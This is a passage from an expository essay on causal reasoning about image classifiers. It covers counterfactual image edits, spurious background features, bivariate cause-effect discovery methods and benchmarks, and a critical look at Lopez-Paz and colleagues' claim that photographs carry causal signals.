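Many papers also use "counterfactual" to mean a picture that is as close as possible to the original but gets a different answer. To find one, they start with the desired answer and search for a picture that produces it. Parafita and Vitrià object that this search can introduce changes that matter only because they tend to accompany the real cause, so the difference between the two pictures may not isolate any one factor.

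Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, raise the further objection that using a generator to draw the new picture explains one black box with another, and that it is hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator's model of a plausible image. Their method doesn't use a generator. Given a brain scan that the classifier labels healthy, it finds the most similar scan labelled diseased by the classifier, and uses ReX to find a small set of pixels in that scan that is enough to produce the "diseased" label. It then gradually shifts the brightness of a small rectangle in the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the label changes, and tries a larger rectangle if it doesn't.

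On brain scans and photographs of skin, the altered pictures stayed closer to the originals than those made by methods that use a generator. The changes need not look like disease. Kelly and colleagues consider this useful for an audit, because users should know if a classifier finds a tumour in a slightly brightened rectangle. But the result is again a patch of pixels, and someone has to work out which property of the patch changed the classifier's answer.

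### Finding causes of the answer without editing anything

Sani and colleagues avoid the problem of editing pictures by using ones that people have already annotated with named features. They add the classifier's answer for each picture and run a causal discovery program on the resulting table. The program tests which features remain linked to the answer when others are held fixed, then draws a graph. An arrow from a feature to the answer means that the feature is a cause of the answer. A two-headed arrow means that the two share a cause that is missing from the table. A third kind of link leaves both possibilities open. The researchers tell the program in advance only that the answer cannot affect what is in the picture.

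One simulation used 5,000 pictures containing bars, circles and rectangles, each paired with a yes-or-no response. The chance of a "yes" was 38% by default, 88% with a vertical bar, 78% with a circle and 98% with both. Rectangles had no effect, but they were more common in pictures with circles, so they were also correlated with "yes". A network learned to predict the response with 81% accuracy. The researchers then withheld the information about circles from the program that looked for causes of the network's answer, as if an annotator had not thought to label them. The program still identified vertical bars as a possible cause, and it linked rectangles to the answer only through a missing common cause.

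They also tried it on two real classifiers. The most stable causes among 26 annotated features were wing shape and wing pattern for a classifier that sorted birds into nine groups. The most stable causes for a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays were fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung tissue and a hazy area called an infiltration. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring, since doctors associate all three with pneumonia. But the comparison group consisted of X-rays whose reports mentioned no findings, so in this sample every finding occurred only in patients with pneumonia. This makes it hard to tell whether the result reflects what the network used or how the researchers chose the X-rays.

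Sani and colleagues' method needs only a classifier's past answers, so it can be used to audit a program that its owner keeps secret. But it relies on assumptions about how correlations reflect causes instead of an intervention. When someone can query the classifier, editing the image gives stronger evidence, and Sani and colleagues propose checking their graphs against realistically altered X-rays once image generators are good enough.

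### How much do ordinary classifiers use the background?

The largest studies of this question edit whole regions. Singla and Feizi added noise to regions that online workers had classed as core or spurious, rather than blacking them out, which would have produced pictures unlike any in the training set. Of the 232 ImageNet classes they studied, 93 had at least one spurious feature among the five examined. In 34 of those 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered a standard network's accuracy at least 20% more than noise on some core feature. Across four standard networks, noise in spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much overall as noise in core regions.

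Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, drew the boundary at the object's outline instead. Their collection, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes such as "ship" and "bird". They add noise either to the object or to the background. If a is the accuracy with a noisy object, b the accuracy with a noisy background and m the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

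(b − a) / (2 · min(m, 1 − m))

The denominator is the largest possible gap for a network with that average, so the result lies between −1 and 1. A network that scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object gets 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

On average, the networks depended more on the object than on the background, a less severe finding than Singla and Feizi's. But many networks were more sensitive to the background in pictures of ships and birds. Surprisingly, the networks were also more sensitive to the background in many individual pictures that they classified with high accuracy. Much of this was not visible in Grad-CAM maps, which overlapped with the object about equally for networks with very different sensitivity to noise.

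Networks trained to withstand small deliberate changes to the pixels relied on the background much more than standard networks of the same type. Singla and Feizi used a network trained this way to pick the features for each class, so the share of spurious features they counted may be higher than it would be for a standard network. The noise tests, however, were run on standard networks.

Damaging a region shows whether a classifier needs it. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues tested whether the background alone is enough to trigger a label. They call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the label when the object is absent. They identified 322 spurious features in 230 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then looked for real photographs that showed the feature without the object. Four networks labelled empty bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car",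 eucalyptus leaves "koala" and jets of water "fireboat". Because the researchers searched for photographs in which the feature was strong, the examples show that such mistakes happen and are shared between networks, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

These three studies appeared between 2021 and 2023, and their figures should not be applied to the vision-language models of 2026, which answer questions about a picture in words. Tests for those models often generate the whole scene. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) uses a language model to write captions for unlikely scenes, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom, and turns the captions into pictures. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) contains 3,049 examples in which the picture contradicts general knowledge, and compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer in the picture and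 to the usual answer. A model can fail such a test without relying on the background, for instance by reporting an object's usual colour whatever its setting.

### Is it wrong to use the feeder?

An edit can show that a classifier's answer depends on water or a bird feeder, but not whether that dependence is a fault. People made that judgement in each of these studies. Singla and Feizi used the majority view of five online workers. Neuhaus and colleagues had one machine-learning researcher review every class, at about 45 seconds each, and a second person's check then reduced the 337 features to 322. In RIVAL10, workers traced the objects and so decided where the background began. Penzel and Denzler's method also relies on people, because it tests only a property that the user has thought of.

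The people judging these features asked whether they belonged to the object, not how they came to be in the scene. A feeder is often why a hummingbird is there, and eucalyptus leaves are why the koala is there, so both are causal features in the sense of Lopez-Paz and colleagues. The fireboat's jet of water and the graffiti on the freight car would not be there without the object, so they are anticausal. All four are spurious by Neuhaus and colleagues' definition, and editing them out of the picture would not show which are causal and which are anticausal.

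Neuhaus and colleagues accept that people also use context to become more confident in a decision. Suppose a camera takes 200 blurred pictures of small flying things, 100 at feeders and 100 elsewhere. Hummingbirds appear in 90 of the feeder pictures and 10 of the others. A classifier that ignores the feeder can do no better than 50% accuracy, while one that uses it reaches 90%. Moayeri and colleagues cite Khani and Liang, who found that removing spurious features can lower accuracy and harm some groups more than others.

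"Hummingbird" may be the classifier's best guess for the empty feeder, because it must choose one of 1,000 labels and this kind of feeder appeared in the training pictures only with hummingbirds. A program that could decline to answer should do so. The networks failed more clearly on Neuhaus and colleagues' photographs of bees on a feeder, where they answered "hummingbird" although "bee" was among the labels and the bees were in plain view.

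It seems reasonable, then, for a classifier to use context when the object is hard to make out and the link between the two is likely to hold wherever people use the classifier. Letting context override a clearly visible object, as the skin classifier did with the patches, is much harder to defend, because a colourful patch beside a melanoma does not make the melanoma benign.

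## How can cause be told from effect without an experiment?

We know from experience that feeders attract hummingbirds, but we could not learn this from a table of how strongly each photograph shows a feeder and a hummingbird. The correlation of X with Y always equals that of Y with X, so it cannot show which one is the cause. Sani and colleagues' program needed many annotated features to find causes without an experiment, but this table has only two variables, so there is no third one to hold fixed.

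*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) uses a simple construction to show that the full data can't settle which variable is the cause any more than the correlation can. Given the altitudes and mean temperatures of many weather stations, we can rank the stations at each altitude by temperature, from 0 for the coldest to 1 for the warmest. The ranks have the same distribution at every altitude, so they are independent of altitude, and a station's altitude and rank together determine its temperature. This is a structural causal model in which altitude and independent noise (the rank) produce temperature. But we could equally rank the stations at each temperature by altitude and get a model in which temperature and noise produce altitude. Both models fit the data perfectly and differ only in their predictions about experiments, such as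 whether heating a station would change its altitude.

Researchers have to add assumptions to choose between the two directions. Mooij and colleagues first assume that one of the variables causes the other, with no confounder, no feedback and no selection of cases that depends on both. They then restrict how noise can enter.

### Noise that is simply added

In an additive noise model, the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause:

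Y = f(X) + E

The cause, X, can raise or lower the average of Y, but the scatter of Y around that average is the same for every value of X. Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, E is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + E. There are six equally likely cases.

| X | E | Y | Y minus its average for that X | X minus its average for that Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
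| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | +0.5 | 0 |

For every value of X, Y lies half a unit above or below its average for that X. But the spread of X depends on Y, since X has only one possible value when Y is 0 or 3 and two when Y is 1 or 2. X therefore can't be a function of Y plus independent noise, because independent noise would have the same spread for every value of Y.

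A more complicated model does run backwards, from Y to X. Let Y be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, and toss a coin that gives N = 0 or 1. Set X to 0 if Y is 0, to N if Y is 1, to 1 + N if Y is 2, and to 2 if Y is 3. This reproduces the six cases exactly, but the coin affects X only when Y is 1 or 2. The model also needs exactly those probabilities for Y. If Y took its four values equally often, the scatter would no longer be constant, because Y would be 0 in two-thirds of the cases with X = 0, while its two possible values would still be equally likely when X = 1.

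With real measurements, the procedure is:

1. fit a curve that predicts Y from X, and another that predicts X from Y;
2. subtract each prediction from the actual value to get the residuals;
3. measure how strongly each set of residuals depends on the variable that the curve used for prediction;
4. choose the direction with the weaker dependence.

Correlation would be useless in step 3 because the numbers in the last column of the table are uncorrelated with Y, even though their spread clearly depends on it. Researchers therefore often use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which, with suitable settings, is zero only if two variables are independent.

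Hoyer and colleagues had already proved that if an additive noise model fits in one direction, one almost never fits in the other. Mooij and colleagues proved that if exactly one direction is additive, a version of the procedure finds it given enough data. Neither proof establishes that the additive direction is the causal one. Mooij and colleagues call that an empirical assumption. They argue that for the non-causal direction to be the additive one, the distribution of the cause would have to match the mechanism in an unlikely way, like the exact probabilities in the coin model.

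### Independence of cause and mechanism

That defence relies on the independence of cause and mechanism, which Schölkopf and colleagues also assumed. Under this assumption, if X causes Y, then P(X) and P(Y | X) carry no information about each other. This is plausible for the weather stations, because where people build stations does not affect how air cools with height. The assumption is less likely to hold when somebody sets the cause with the effect in mind, as a doctor does when choosing a dose.

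The principle can reveal a direction even when there is no noise. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y = X². Half of the X values are below 0.5, so half of the Y values are below 0.25. The Y values therefore crowd together near 0, which is where the reverse function, X = √Y, is steepest. This match needs an explanation if Y is the cause, but it follows from the squaring if X is the cause. Lopez-Paz and colleagues call such a trace in the data a causal footprint.

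Other researchers express the principle in terms of complexity. If K is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and X causes Y, then up to a constant

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y))

Nobody can compute K in general, so practical methods use a particular way of encoding the data instead. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026) tested how much the first term on each side contributes in four such methods. The difference between those terms alone ranked directions about as well as guessing, scoring 49.0% to 55.6% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, while the complete methods scored 68.1% to 80.5%. The methods' accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from how well one variable predicts the other, so their results are weak evidence for the principle behind them.

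### When the tie cannot be broken

Additive noise fails to identify the direction in the most familiar model in statistics, a straight line with Gaussian (bell-curve) variables. Let X and E be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = X + E. Then we can also write

X = Y/2 + E′, where E′ = (X − E)/2

E′ is uncorrelated with Y and, because the variables are jointly Gaussian, also independent of Y. Both directions therefore fit an additive-noise model, and more data would not help tell them apart. In general, if Y = αX + E, the slope of the reverse line is β = ασ²_X / (α²σ²_X + σ²_E), where σ²_X and σ²_E are the variances of X and E.

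One option is to assume that X and E have equal variance, which Peters and Bühlmann proved is enough to identify the causal direction. In the example, the forward model has variances of 1 and 1, while the reverse model has 2 for Y and 0.5 for E′. But this comparison depends on the units. If someone records X in centimetres instead of metres, its variance rises 10,000-fold, and the reverse model comes closer to having equal variances than the true one does.

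A hidden confounder is a more serious problem, because it can produce a clear but wrong answer. Suppose an unrecorded variable Z is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, X is a copy of Z, and Y = Z + E. The six cases in the table are the same as before, so the procedure again gives X as the cause, although changing X would now have no effect on Y. Mooij and colleagues do not claim that their methods can distinguish a confounder from a direct cause.

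Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, tried to detect confounding with an ordinary file compressor. The program sorts the points by X and compresses the Y values in that order, then does the same with the variables swapped. It chooses X as the cause if sorting by X makes Y more compressible than sorting by Y makes X. On 500 simulated pairs with a direct cause, it was right 88.6% of the time. On 500 pairs with only a confounder, it chose each direction about equally often, and its confidence scores were usually much lower (a median of 0.013 against 0.082), so a low score could serve as a warning. SLOPE, a method that compares the description lengths of fitted curves, gave no such warning on the same pairs. The compressor's warning cannot work in every case, because in the example with Z the confounded data and the direct data are identical, and any score computed from them would be the same.

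### One hundred pairs with known answers

Testing these methods requires pairs of variables whose causal direction people already know. Mooij and colleagues collected 100 such pairs from 37 data sets, now known as the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. They include the altitude and temperature of weather stations, and the age of abalones and various measures of their weight. Pairs from the same data set resemble each other, so the researchers weighted them to count together as one example, which gives the collection only 37 independent examples.

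The original additive noise method got 63% right, with a margin of about 10 percentage points, and was still one of the best overall. Methods of this type got up to 85% right on simulated pairs, including some with a confounder as well as a direct effect. Because Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods, some would have scored well by luck. They estimated that an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independent examples to be statistically significant.

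The true directions are also not known for certain, because the collectors relied on their understanding of each subject to decide them. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026) notes that nobody has established the directions by intervention and that some pairs may have hidden confounders.

### Learning the footprints from examples

Lopez-Paz and colleagues considered it tedious to list causal footprints one by one, and expected any such list to be incomplete. They trained a neural network to recognise them instead, and called it the Neural Causation Coefficient (NCC). Its input is a scatterplot, treated as a bag of m points in no particular order:

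NCC = ψ( (1/m) Σ φ(xⱼ, yⱼ) )

The first network, φ, turns each point into a list of numbers. The program averages these lists, and the second network, ψ, turns the average into a number between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means "X causes Y" and a value near 1 means "Y causes X". Because of the averaging, the order of the points doesn't matter, and the same networks can handle a scatterplot of any size.

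For the six cases, such averages can be computed from x and y, which are X and Y shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The average of xy is the correlation, 0.85, whichever variable comes first, but the average of x³y is 1.28 and that of xy³ is 1.63. Means, variances and correlations are the same in both directions, so the signal has to come from higher-order quantities like these. In the linear Gaussian example, the two higher averages would be equal too. Training adjusts NCC's φ and ψ together, so its designers did not choose any of these quantities in advance.

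Real pairs with known directions are scarce, so the researchers generated the training data. For each scatterplot, their program:

1. draws the values of the cause from a random mixture of one to five Gaussian distributions;
2. draws a random smooth curve through four or five points to serve as the mechanism;
3. adds Gaussian noise whose spread follows a second random curve, so that it can vary with the cause;
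4. rescales both variables to mean 0 and variance 1, which removes any clue from their units.

Each scatterplot appears twice in training, once in each order and with opposite labels. The final answer also combines both orders:

P(X causes Y) = ½ · (1 − NCC(x, y) + NCC(y, x))

If the network gives 0.2 for one order and 0.7 for the other, the result is 0.75. Swapping the variables gives 0.25. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the answer cannot depend on which variable is in the first column.

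NCC identified the right direction for 79% of the Tübingen pairs, compared with 75% for the previous best method, which used a fixed φ. Lopez-Paz and colleagues selected the network by its accuracy on synthetic data, so they had not tuned it to the benchmark. Its accuracy on real measurements, such as those of altitudes and abalones, is remarkable for a network trained only on random curves. The improvement over the earlier method is less certain. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error of a 79% accuracy would be about four points, as large as the gap between the methods, and these pairs are not independent.

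### The benchmark ten years later

The Tübingen collection has grown to 108 pairs, and Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, describe it as the only widely accepted real-world benchmark of its kind. Accuracy on it has hardly risen. In their 2026 comparison of 21 methods and variants, which did not include NCC, SLOPE scored highest at 73.3%, and an additive noise method scored 60.4%. They excluded another method because it trains on the benchmark, and advised caution about two others for the same reason.

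Published figures are often higher because researchers score their methods differently. SLOPE's published accuracy is 82.4%. Stienstra ran its original code, forced a decision on every pair, and got 77.2%. Counting only the pairs on which SLOPE did not abstain gave 81.7%. The file compressor got 76.0% on the same 100 pairs, and its difference from SLOPE's 77.2% is well within chance. The compressor has no trained parameters, so a score in the mid-70s does not show that a method has learned anything sophisticated about causes.

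It may not even show that a method detects causal direction. The compressor should have been right about half the time on noise-free, perfectly reversible relationships, but it was right 27.6% of the time because rounding the values to 256 levels had created differences between the directions. Mooij and colleagues had found a similar problem with a method that only compares each variable's standard deviation with its range. The method ignores which X belongs to which Y, yet it did better than chance on the real pairs, though not on simulated ones. RECI, a method that compares prediction errors, worked when Stienstra rescaled each variable to run from 0 to 1, but fell to chance when each had a variance of 1 instead. Causes in the real pairs also tend to take fewer distinct values than effects, which methods could use as a clue. This may not fully explain their results, because Brogueira and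 Figueiredo's own method did just as well on the pairs in which both variables took many distinct values.

Results on synthetic benchmarks depend even more on how the designers built them. The table shows the accuracy of SLOPE and the quantile-based method bQCD in the 2026 comparison.

| Pairs | SLOPE | bQCD |
|---|---|---|
| Tübingen | 73.3% | 69.6% |
| Synthetic, additive noise | 18% | 100% |
| Synthetic, noise with a varying spread | 21% | 100% |
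| Synthetic, multiplicative noise | 7% | 100% |
| Synthetic, from a collection called CE-Multi | 88.7% | 49% |

An accuracy of 7% is much worse than guessing, and reversing every answer would give 93%. SLOPE must be responding to a consistent pattern in these data that indicates the cause in some collections and the effect in others. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) reports the same kind of reversal for RESIT, a form of the additive noise test. RESIT was right on every pair with additive noise, but on only 3% of one set with varying spread and 5% of the set with multiplicative noise.

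A method can correct for noise whose spread varies with X if it models that variation. Klippert, Huynh and Marx (2026), in *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression*, assume that Y = f(X) + g(X) · E, where g(X) stretches or shrinks the noise E. They estimate the average and spread of Y at each X with a network already trained on many other tables, divide each residual by the spread, and then test for independence as before. Their method averaged 90.04% over 19 benchmarks. That average can hide large differences between benchmarks, so we can't infer from it how the method would do on a new kind of data.

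### Do learned methods escape the assumptions?

Networks trained on synthetic pairs have not clearly outperformed the older methods on real ones. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) trained a network on pictures of synthetic scatterplots, and it averaged 67.0% on the real Tübingen pairs. They chose the mix of synthetic pairs so that nine existing methods would score about the same on it as on the Tübingen pairs. The benchmark therefore had some influence on the training. *FoundCause* (2026), whose synthetic training data include hidden confounders, scored 76.5% when every pair counted equally. With the benchmark's usual weights it scored 68.4%, slightly less than two older methods.

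In an earlier paper, Lopez-Paz and other colleagues hoped that learning from examples would greatly reduce the need to spell out assumptions in advance. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a different network, CSIvA, after rescaling all the data to remove clues from the units. CSIvA did well on new data from the kind of model it had trained on. It did about as well as chance when the test data came from another kind, such as one with curved relationships instead of straight-line ones. It never beat chance on linear Gaussian data, regardless of what it had trained on.

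One of their experiments used a special distribution that fits either causal direction. It can come from a straight line with skewed noise if X is the cause, or from a curve with different noise if Y is. Networks trained only on the first model identified X as the cause, and those trained only on the second identified Y. Networks trained on equal numbers of both were right about half the time. The networks' answers therefore depended on the causal assumption built into their training data.

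Such exact ties are rare, and Montagna and colleagues found that varied training helps. Networks trained on the wrong kind of mechanism had an error rate of about 50% on straight lines and on curves. Training CSIvA on several kinds reduced this to about 20%. NCC's training data was also varied, but the noise was always Gaussian and the curves were always smooth. Its score on the Tübingen pairs suggests that many of them are similar enough to its training data for it to work. Lopez-Paz and colleagues went on to apply NCC to the scores that a network computes from photographs, and it is much harder to know whether those are similar enough too.

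## Do collections of photographs carry a signal of cause and effect?

Image classifiers are good at answering "Is there a car in this image?" Lopez-Paz and colleagues wanted to get closer to answering a harder question, "Why is there a car in this image?" They claim that large collections of photographs contain statistical evidence about the answer, and that NCC, the network they had trained on synthetic scatterplots, can detect it. Their experiment found a consistent pattern, but causes in the scene are only one possible explanation for it.

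### Two hypotheses

Lopez-Paz and colleagues use the removal test. By this test, a bridge causes the presence of the car on it, because removing the bridge would also remove the car, while removing the car would leave the bridge in place. They attribute such asymmetries to the causal dispositions of the objects in a scene.

The result of the test can depend on how we imagine the removal, as with the child and the tricycle. In *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a circularity in such cases. An action counts as an intervention on a variable only if it affected everything else through that variable, and deciding whether it did already requires a causal model. They propose starting from a set of elementary actions instead.

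Lopez-Paz and colleagues' first hypothesis is that the statistics of an image collection reveal asymmetries between object categories. They could not check this directly, because image collections have no labels for which objects would disappear if another were removed. Their second hypothesis relies on the boxes people had already drawn around objects. They predict that anticausal features, which are present because the object is, tend to be object features, whose scores depend mostly on pixels inside the box. They predict no such link between causal features and context features, because a car's surroundings can contain both a cause (the road) and an effect (the shadow).

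NCC was trained without any data from photographs, and the boxes record where objects are, not what caused them to be there. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that if NCC's outputs still match the boxes in the predicted way, NCC must have distinguished causal from anticausal features. It could do this only if the photographs carry a causal signal, so the researchers take evidence for the second hypothesis as evidence for the first.

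### From photographs to scatterplots

The experiment had five steps:

1. A network trained on ImageNet turned each photograph into 512 feature scores.
2. A second network turned the feature scores into a score for each of 20 categories, such as car, dog, chair and person. It had trained on 11,541 photographs from a collection called PASCAL VOC 2012.
3. For each feature and category, the researchers plotted one score against the other for 99,309 photographs from Microsoft's COCO collection, and NCC estimated the causal direction.
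4. For each category, they picked the 1% of features with the highest causal scores and the 1% with the highest anticausal scores, or about five of each.
5. They measured how much each of these features depended on the object and on its context.

The category scores are log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the network's probability for the category. The researchers used these instead of yes-or-no labels because NCC was trained on continuous numbers.

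Pairing 512 features with 20 categories gives 10,240 scatterplots. Each shows only one feature, and the other 511 act as noise, so the links between features and categories were much weaker than those in NCC's training data. To stop NCC from finding a causal direction between unrelated variables, the researchers retrained it with additional scatterplots in which they had shuffled one variable and set the correct answer to ½. This version also got 79% of the Tübingen pairs right.

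For step 5, they blacked out either the object's box or everything outside it. Let fⱼ be a feature's score on photograph j, fⱼᶜ its score when only the context is visible, and fⱼᵒ its score when only the object is visible. Then

object ratio = Σ |fⱼᶜ − fⱼ| / Σ |fⱼ|

context ratio = Σ |fⱼᵒ − fⱼ| / Σ |fⱼ|

where the sums run over the photographs. Suppose a feature that responds to wheels scores 4 and 6 on two photographs of cars. It scores 1 and 1 when the cars are blacked out, and 3 and 6 when the surroundings are. Its object ratio is (3 + 5) / 10 = 0.8 and its context ratio is (1 + 0) / 10 = 0.1.

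### Twenty out of twenty

In all 20 categories, the top anticausal features had a higher average object ratio than the top causal features. With the top 20% instead, or about 100 features of each kind, this held in 16 of the 20 categories. The context ratios showed no consistent difference.

Stronger correlation between object features and the category does not explain these results, because the researchers found nothing similar when they ranked features by correlation or by its absolute value. Greater sensitivity of the anticausal features to any large black area does not explain the results either, because it should have raised their context ratios too.

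Lopez-Paz and colleagues became more confident between versions of the paper, although the main counts stayed the same. In 2016 they wrote that their experiments "indicate the existence" of causal signals in images. In 2017 they wrote that the paper "establishes" this, and they considered the second hypothesis true "with high certainty". They still expect computer vision to need significant algorithmic advances before programs can use the signal to reason about scenes. They also call for larger real-world datasets, methods for more than two variables, and work on videos, in which the order of events is visible.

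### What else could NCC have detected?

Since correlation does not reproduce the pattern, the pattern must come from the shapes of the scatterplots. Those shapes depend on the second network as well as the scene, because that network computes the category scores from the feature scores. Changing the wheel score inside the program could therefore change the car score, but not the reverse. Lopez-Paz and colleagues treat the scores as proxies for things in the scene and assume that there is no direct causal link between a feature score and a category score, which is hard to reconcile with this computation.

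Suppose the wheel score is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the road score is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the car score is their sum. These are the six cases from the earlier table on additive noise, with the wheel score as X and the road score as the noise. The additive noise procedure therefore identifies the wheel score as the cause of the car score. This is correct for the program, but according to Lopez-Paz and colleagues, the car causes the presence of wheels in the street.

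However, the network's wiring does not obviously explain their result. They compared features with one another, so a general tilt towards "causal" could cancel out. A network that recognises cars probably also relies most on features of cars, so its wiring should make these features look the most causal, not the most anticausal. The difficulty is that the scatterplots may reflect both the network's computation and cause and effect in the world, which run in opposite directions for wheels.

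Differences in noise could explain the result better. Many features of a car probably carry much the same information, so a category score that combines them should be a less noisy measure of the car than any one of them. Suppose the car score is 0 when a car is hidden, 1 when it is partly visible and 2 when it is fully visible. The score of a feature that responds to bodywork equals the car score plus 0 or 1, depending on the paint. This gives the same six cases as before, with the car score as X, so the procedure identifies the car score as the cause of the bodywork score.

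NCC would also classify a second, noisier car detector's reading as an effect of the first's, although neither reading causes the other. A road feature also responds to roads without cars, so its score looks less like the car score with added noise. NCC might therefore have ranked object features as anticausal simply because they are noisy measurements of the object. The researchers' correlation check does not rule this out, because correlation cannot show which of two measurements is noisier. This explanation is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by adding noise to the category scores, or by computing them with a separate network that does not use the 512 features.

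NCC also could not report a common cause, because its training examples had one variable causing the other or, after the retraining, no link at all. Lopez-Paz (2016), in *From Dependence to Causation*, acknowledges that data on two variables alone cannot rule out a confounder, but argues that the possible explanations may not be equally likely in the real world. The thesis also describes a related method that learned from labelled examples to tell a direct cause from a hidden common cause, and was right 80% of the time on data from a public competition. A version of NCC that could report a common cause might have given different answers for the photographs.

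### How photographers affect the statistics

Lopez-Paz and colleagues warn that collections of photographs have strong selection biases, because people often take pictures to show particular objects. Methods for finding which of two variables causes the other generally assume no such selection.

In a hypothetical set of 400 moments on a street, a bus is present in half and a car in half, independently, so each of the four combinations occurs 100 times. A photographer takes a picture whenever at least one vehicle is present, which gives 300 pictures. A car appears in 100 of the 200 pictures with a bus and in all 100 pictures without one. A car is therefore half as likely to appear in a picture with a bus as in one without, although neither vehicle affects whether the other is on the street.

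When the variables are scores instead of yes-or-no facts, selection can also change the shape of the scatterplot that NCC uses. For example, if photographers usually centre the main object and keep it in focus, features inside its box will vary differently from features of the background. It is hard to say how much this affected the result, because the collection contains no record of the pictures people decided not to take.

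### Is the chance one in a million?

Lopez-Paz and colleagues calculate that the probability of getting the predicted result in all 20 categories by chance would be 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. This treats the categories as independent tosses of a fair coin, but they all share the same 512 features, photographs and two networks, and NCC judged every scatterplot. Some features might respond to any foreground object, from dogs to buses, and also have a distribution that NCC tends to label as an effect. A few such features could produce the predicted result in many categories at once.

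If the 20 categories behaved like five independent groups, the probability would be 1 in 32. There is no obvious way to tell from the published counts how many independent groups there are. The result for the top 20% of features would be less striking even if the categories were independent, because the probability of at least 16 successes in 20 fair coin tosses is about 0.6%.

A better comparison would repeatedly shuffle NCC's scores among the 512 features, using the same reassignment for every category, and count how often all 20 categories still came out as predicted. This would account for the shared features, but it would not show that NCC's scores measure causation. A small probability would suggest that the scores are related to the boxes, but a difference in noise would also produce such a relation.

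### "Bus causes car"

In a footnote, Lopez-Paz and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment that applied NCC to pairs of category scores. This comes closer to the first hypothesis, which is about relations between objects. The strongest results were:

- "bus causes car";
- "chair causes plant" and "chair causes sofa";
- "dining table causes bottle", "dining table causes chair" and "dining table causes plant";
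- "television causes chair" and "television causes sofa".

Some of these pass the removal test. A bottle on a dining table would have nothing to stand on without the table, and people put dining chairs where the table is. "Television causes sofa" is arguable, since many people arrange their sofa to face the television. But they might well keep the sofa if they got rid of the television.

Other pairs seem to appear together because of a confounder. Removing a bus would leave the cars on the road, and both are there because the street is busy. A chair and a plant appear together because both are in a living room, and the plant would still be there without the chair. NCC had to treat these pairs as either cause and effect or unrelated, although they are clearly related.

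Lopez-Paz and colleagues present the list as a side result, so judging the main experiment by it would be unfair. But the list is useful because readers can check the pairs against common sense, which they can't do for an unnamed feature among 512. Causal graphs of scenes that people have labelled by hand would allow a more systematic check.

The photo result also needs replication. *Neural Causation Coefficient*, an unofficial version of the code by the programmer euphoria0-0, reports 78.74% accuracy on the Tübingen pairs, almost the same as the original 79%. This supports the claim that NCC works on the benchmark. The project also includes code for running NCC on the COCO photographs, but its summary gives no result for them, so it does not support the claim about images.

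### Networks with a "causality map"

Terziyan and Vitko (2023), in *Causality-Aware Convolutional Neural Networks for Advanced Image Classification and Generation*, try to use causal signals in images to improve classifiers. They extend the example of the car on the bridge. Replacing the car with a bicycle leaves the scene plausible, but a tank on a light wooden bridge looks wrong, so the type of bridge seems to affect the type of vehicle. They describe the signals in such scenes as "weak but better than nothing".

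Terziyan and Vitko's network calculates a number for every pair of features in a single picture, without using NCC, and collects these numbers in a table called the causality map. The network starts from the same kind of grids as Grad-CAM, with one grid for each pattern. Terziyan and Vitko scale the grid values to between 0 and 1 and interpret them as probabilities that the pattern is present. They then estimate P(i | j), the conditional probability of feature i given feature j.

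*Exploiting Causality Signals in Medical Images* (Carloni and Colantonio, 2023) treats i as a cause of j if P(i | j) is greater than P(j | i). The idea resembles the removal test. If wheels almost never appear without a car but cars often appear without visible wheels, then P(car | wheels) is greater than P(wheels | car), and the car counts as the cause.

The rule fails in other cases, even with exact probabilities from a large collection. Since P(i | j) = P(i and j) / P(j) and P(j | i) = P(i and j) / P(i), P(i | j) is larger whenever i is more common than j. Suppose that in 100 photographs, umbrellas appear in 30, visible rain in 10, and both in 9. Then P(umbrella | rain) is 90% and P(rain | umbrella) is 30%, so the rule implies that umbrellas cause rain.

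The causality map does not contain even this much information, because its formulas do not measure how often two features appear together. Terziyan and Vitko propose two. The simpler one multiplies the largest value in each grid and divides by the sum of the values in grid j:

P(i | j) = max(Fᵢ) · max(Fⱼ) / Σ Fⱼ

The numerator is again the same in both directions, so the feature with the larger total counts as the cause. For example, if feature i's grid has two cells with values 0.8 and 0.2, and feature j's has two with values 0.4 and 0.2, then P(i | j) = 0.32 / 0.6 = 0.53 and P(j | i) = 0.32 / 1.0 = 0.32, so feature i counts as the cause.

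The other formula uses the Lehmer mean, a family of averages with an adjustable setting p:

LMₚ(F) = Σ Fᵖ⁺¹ / Σ Fᵖ

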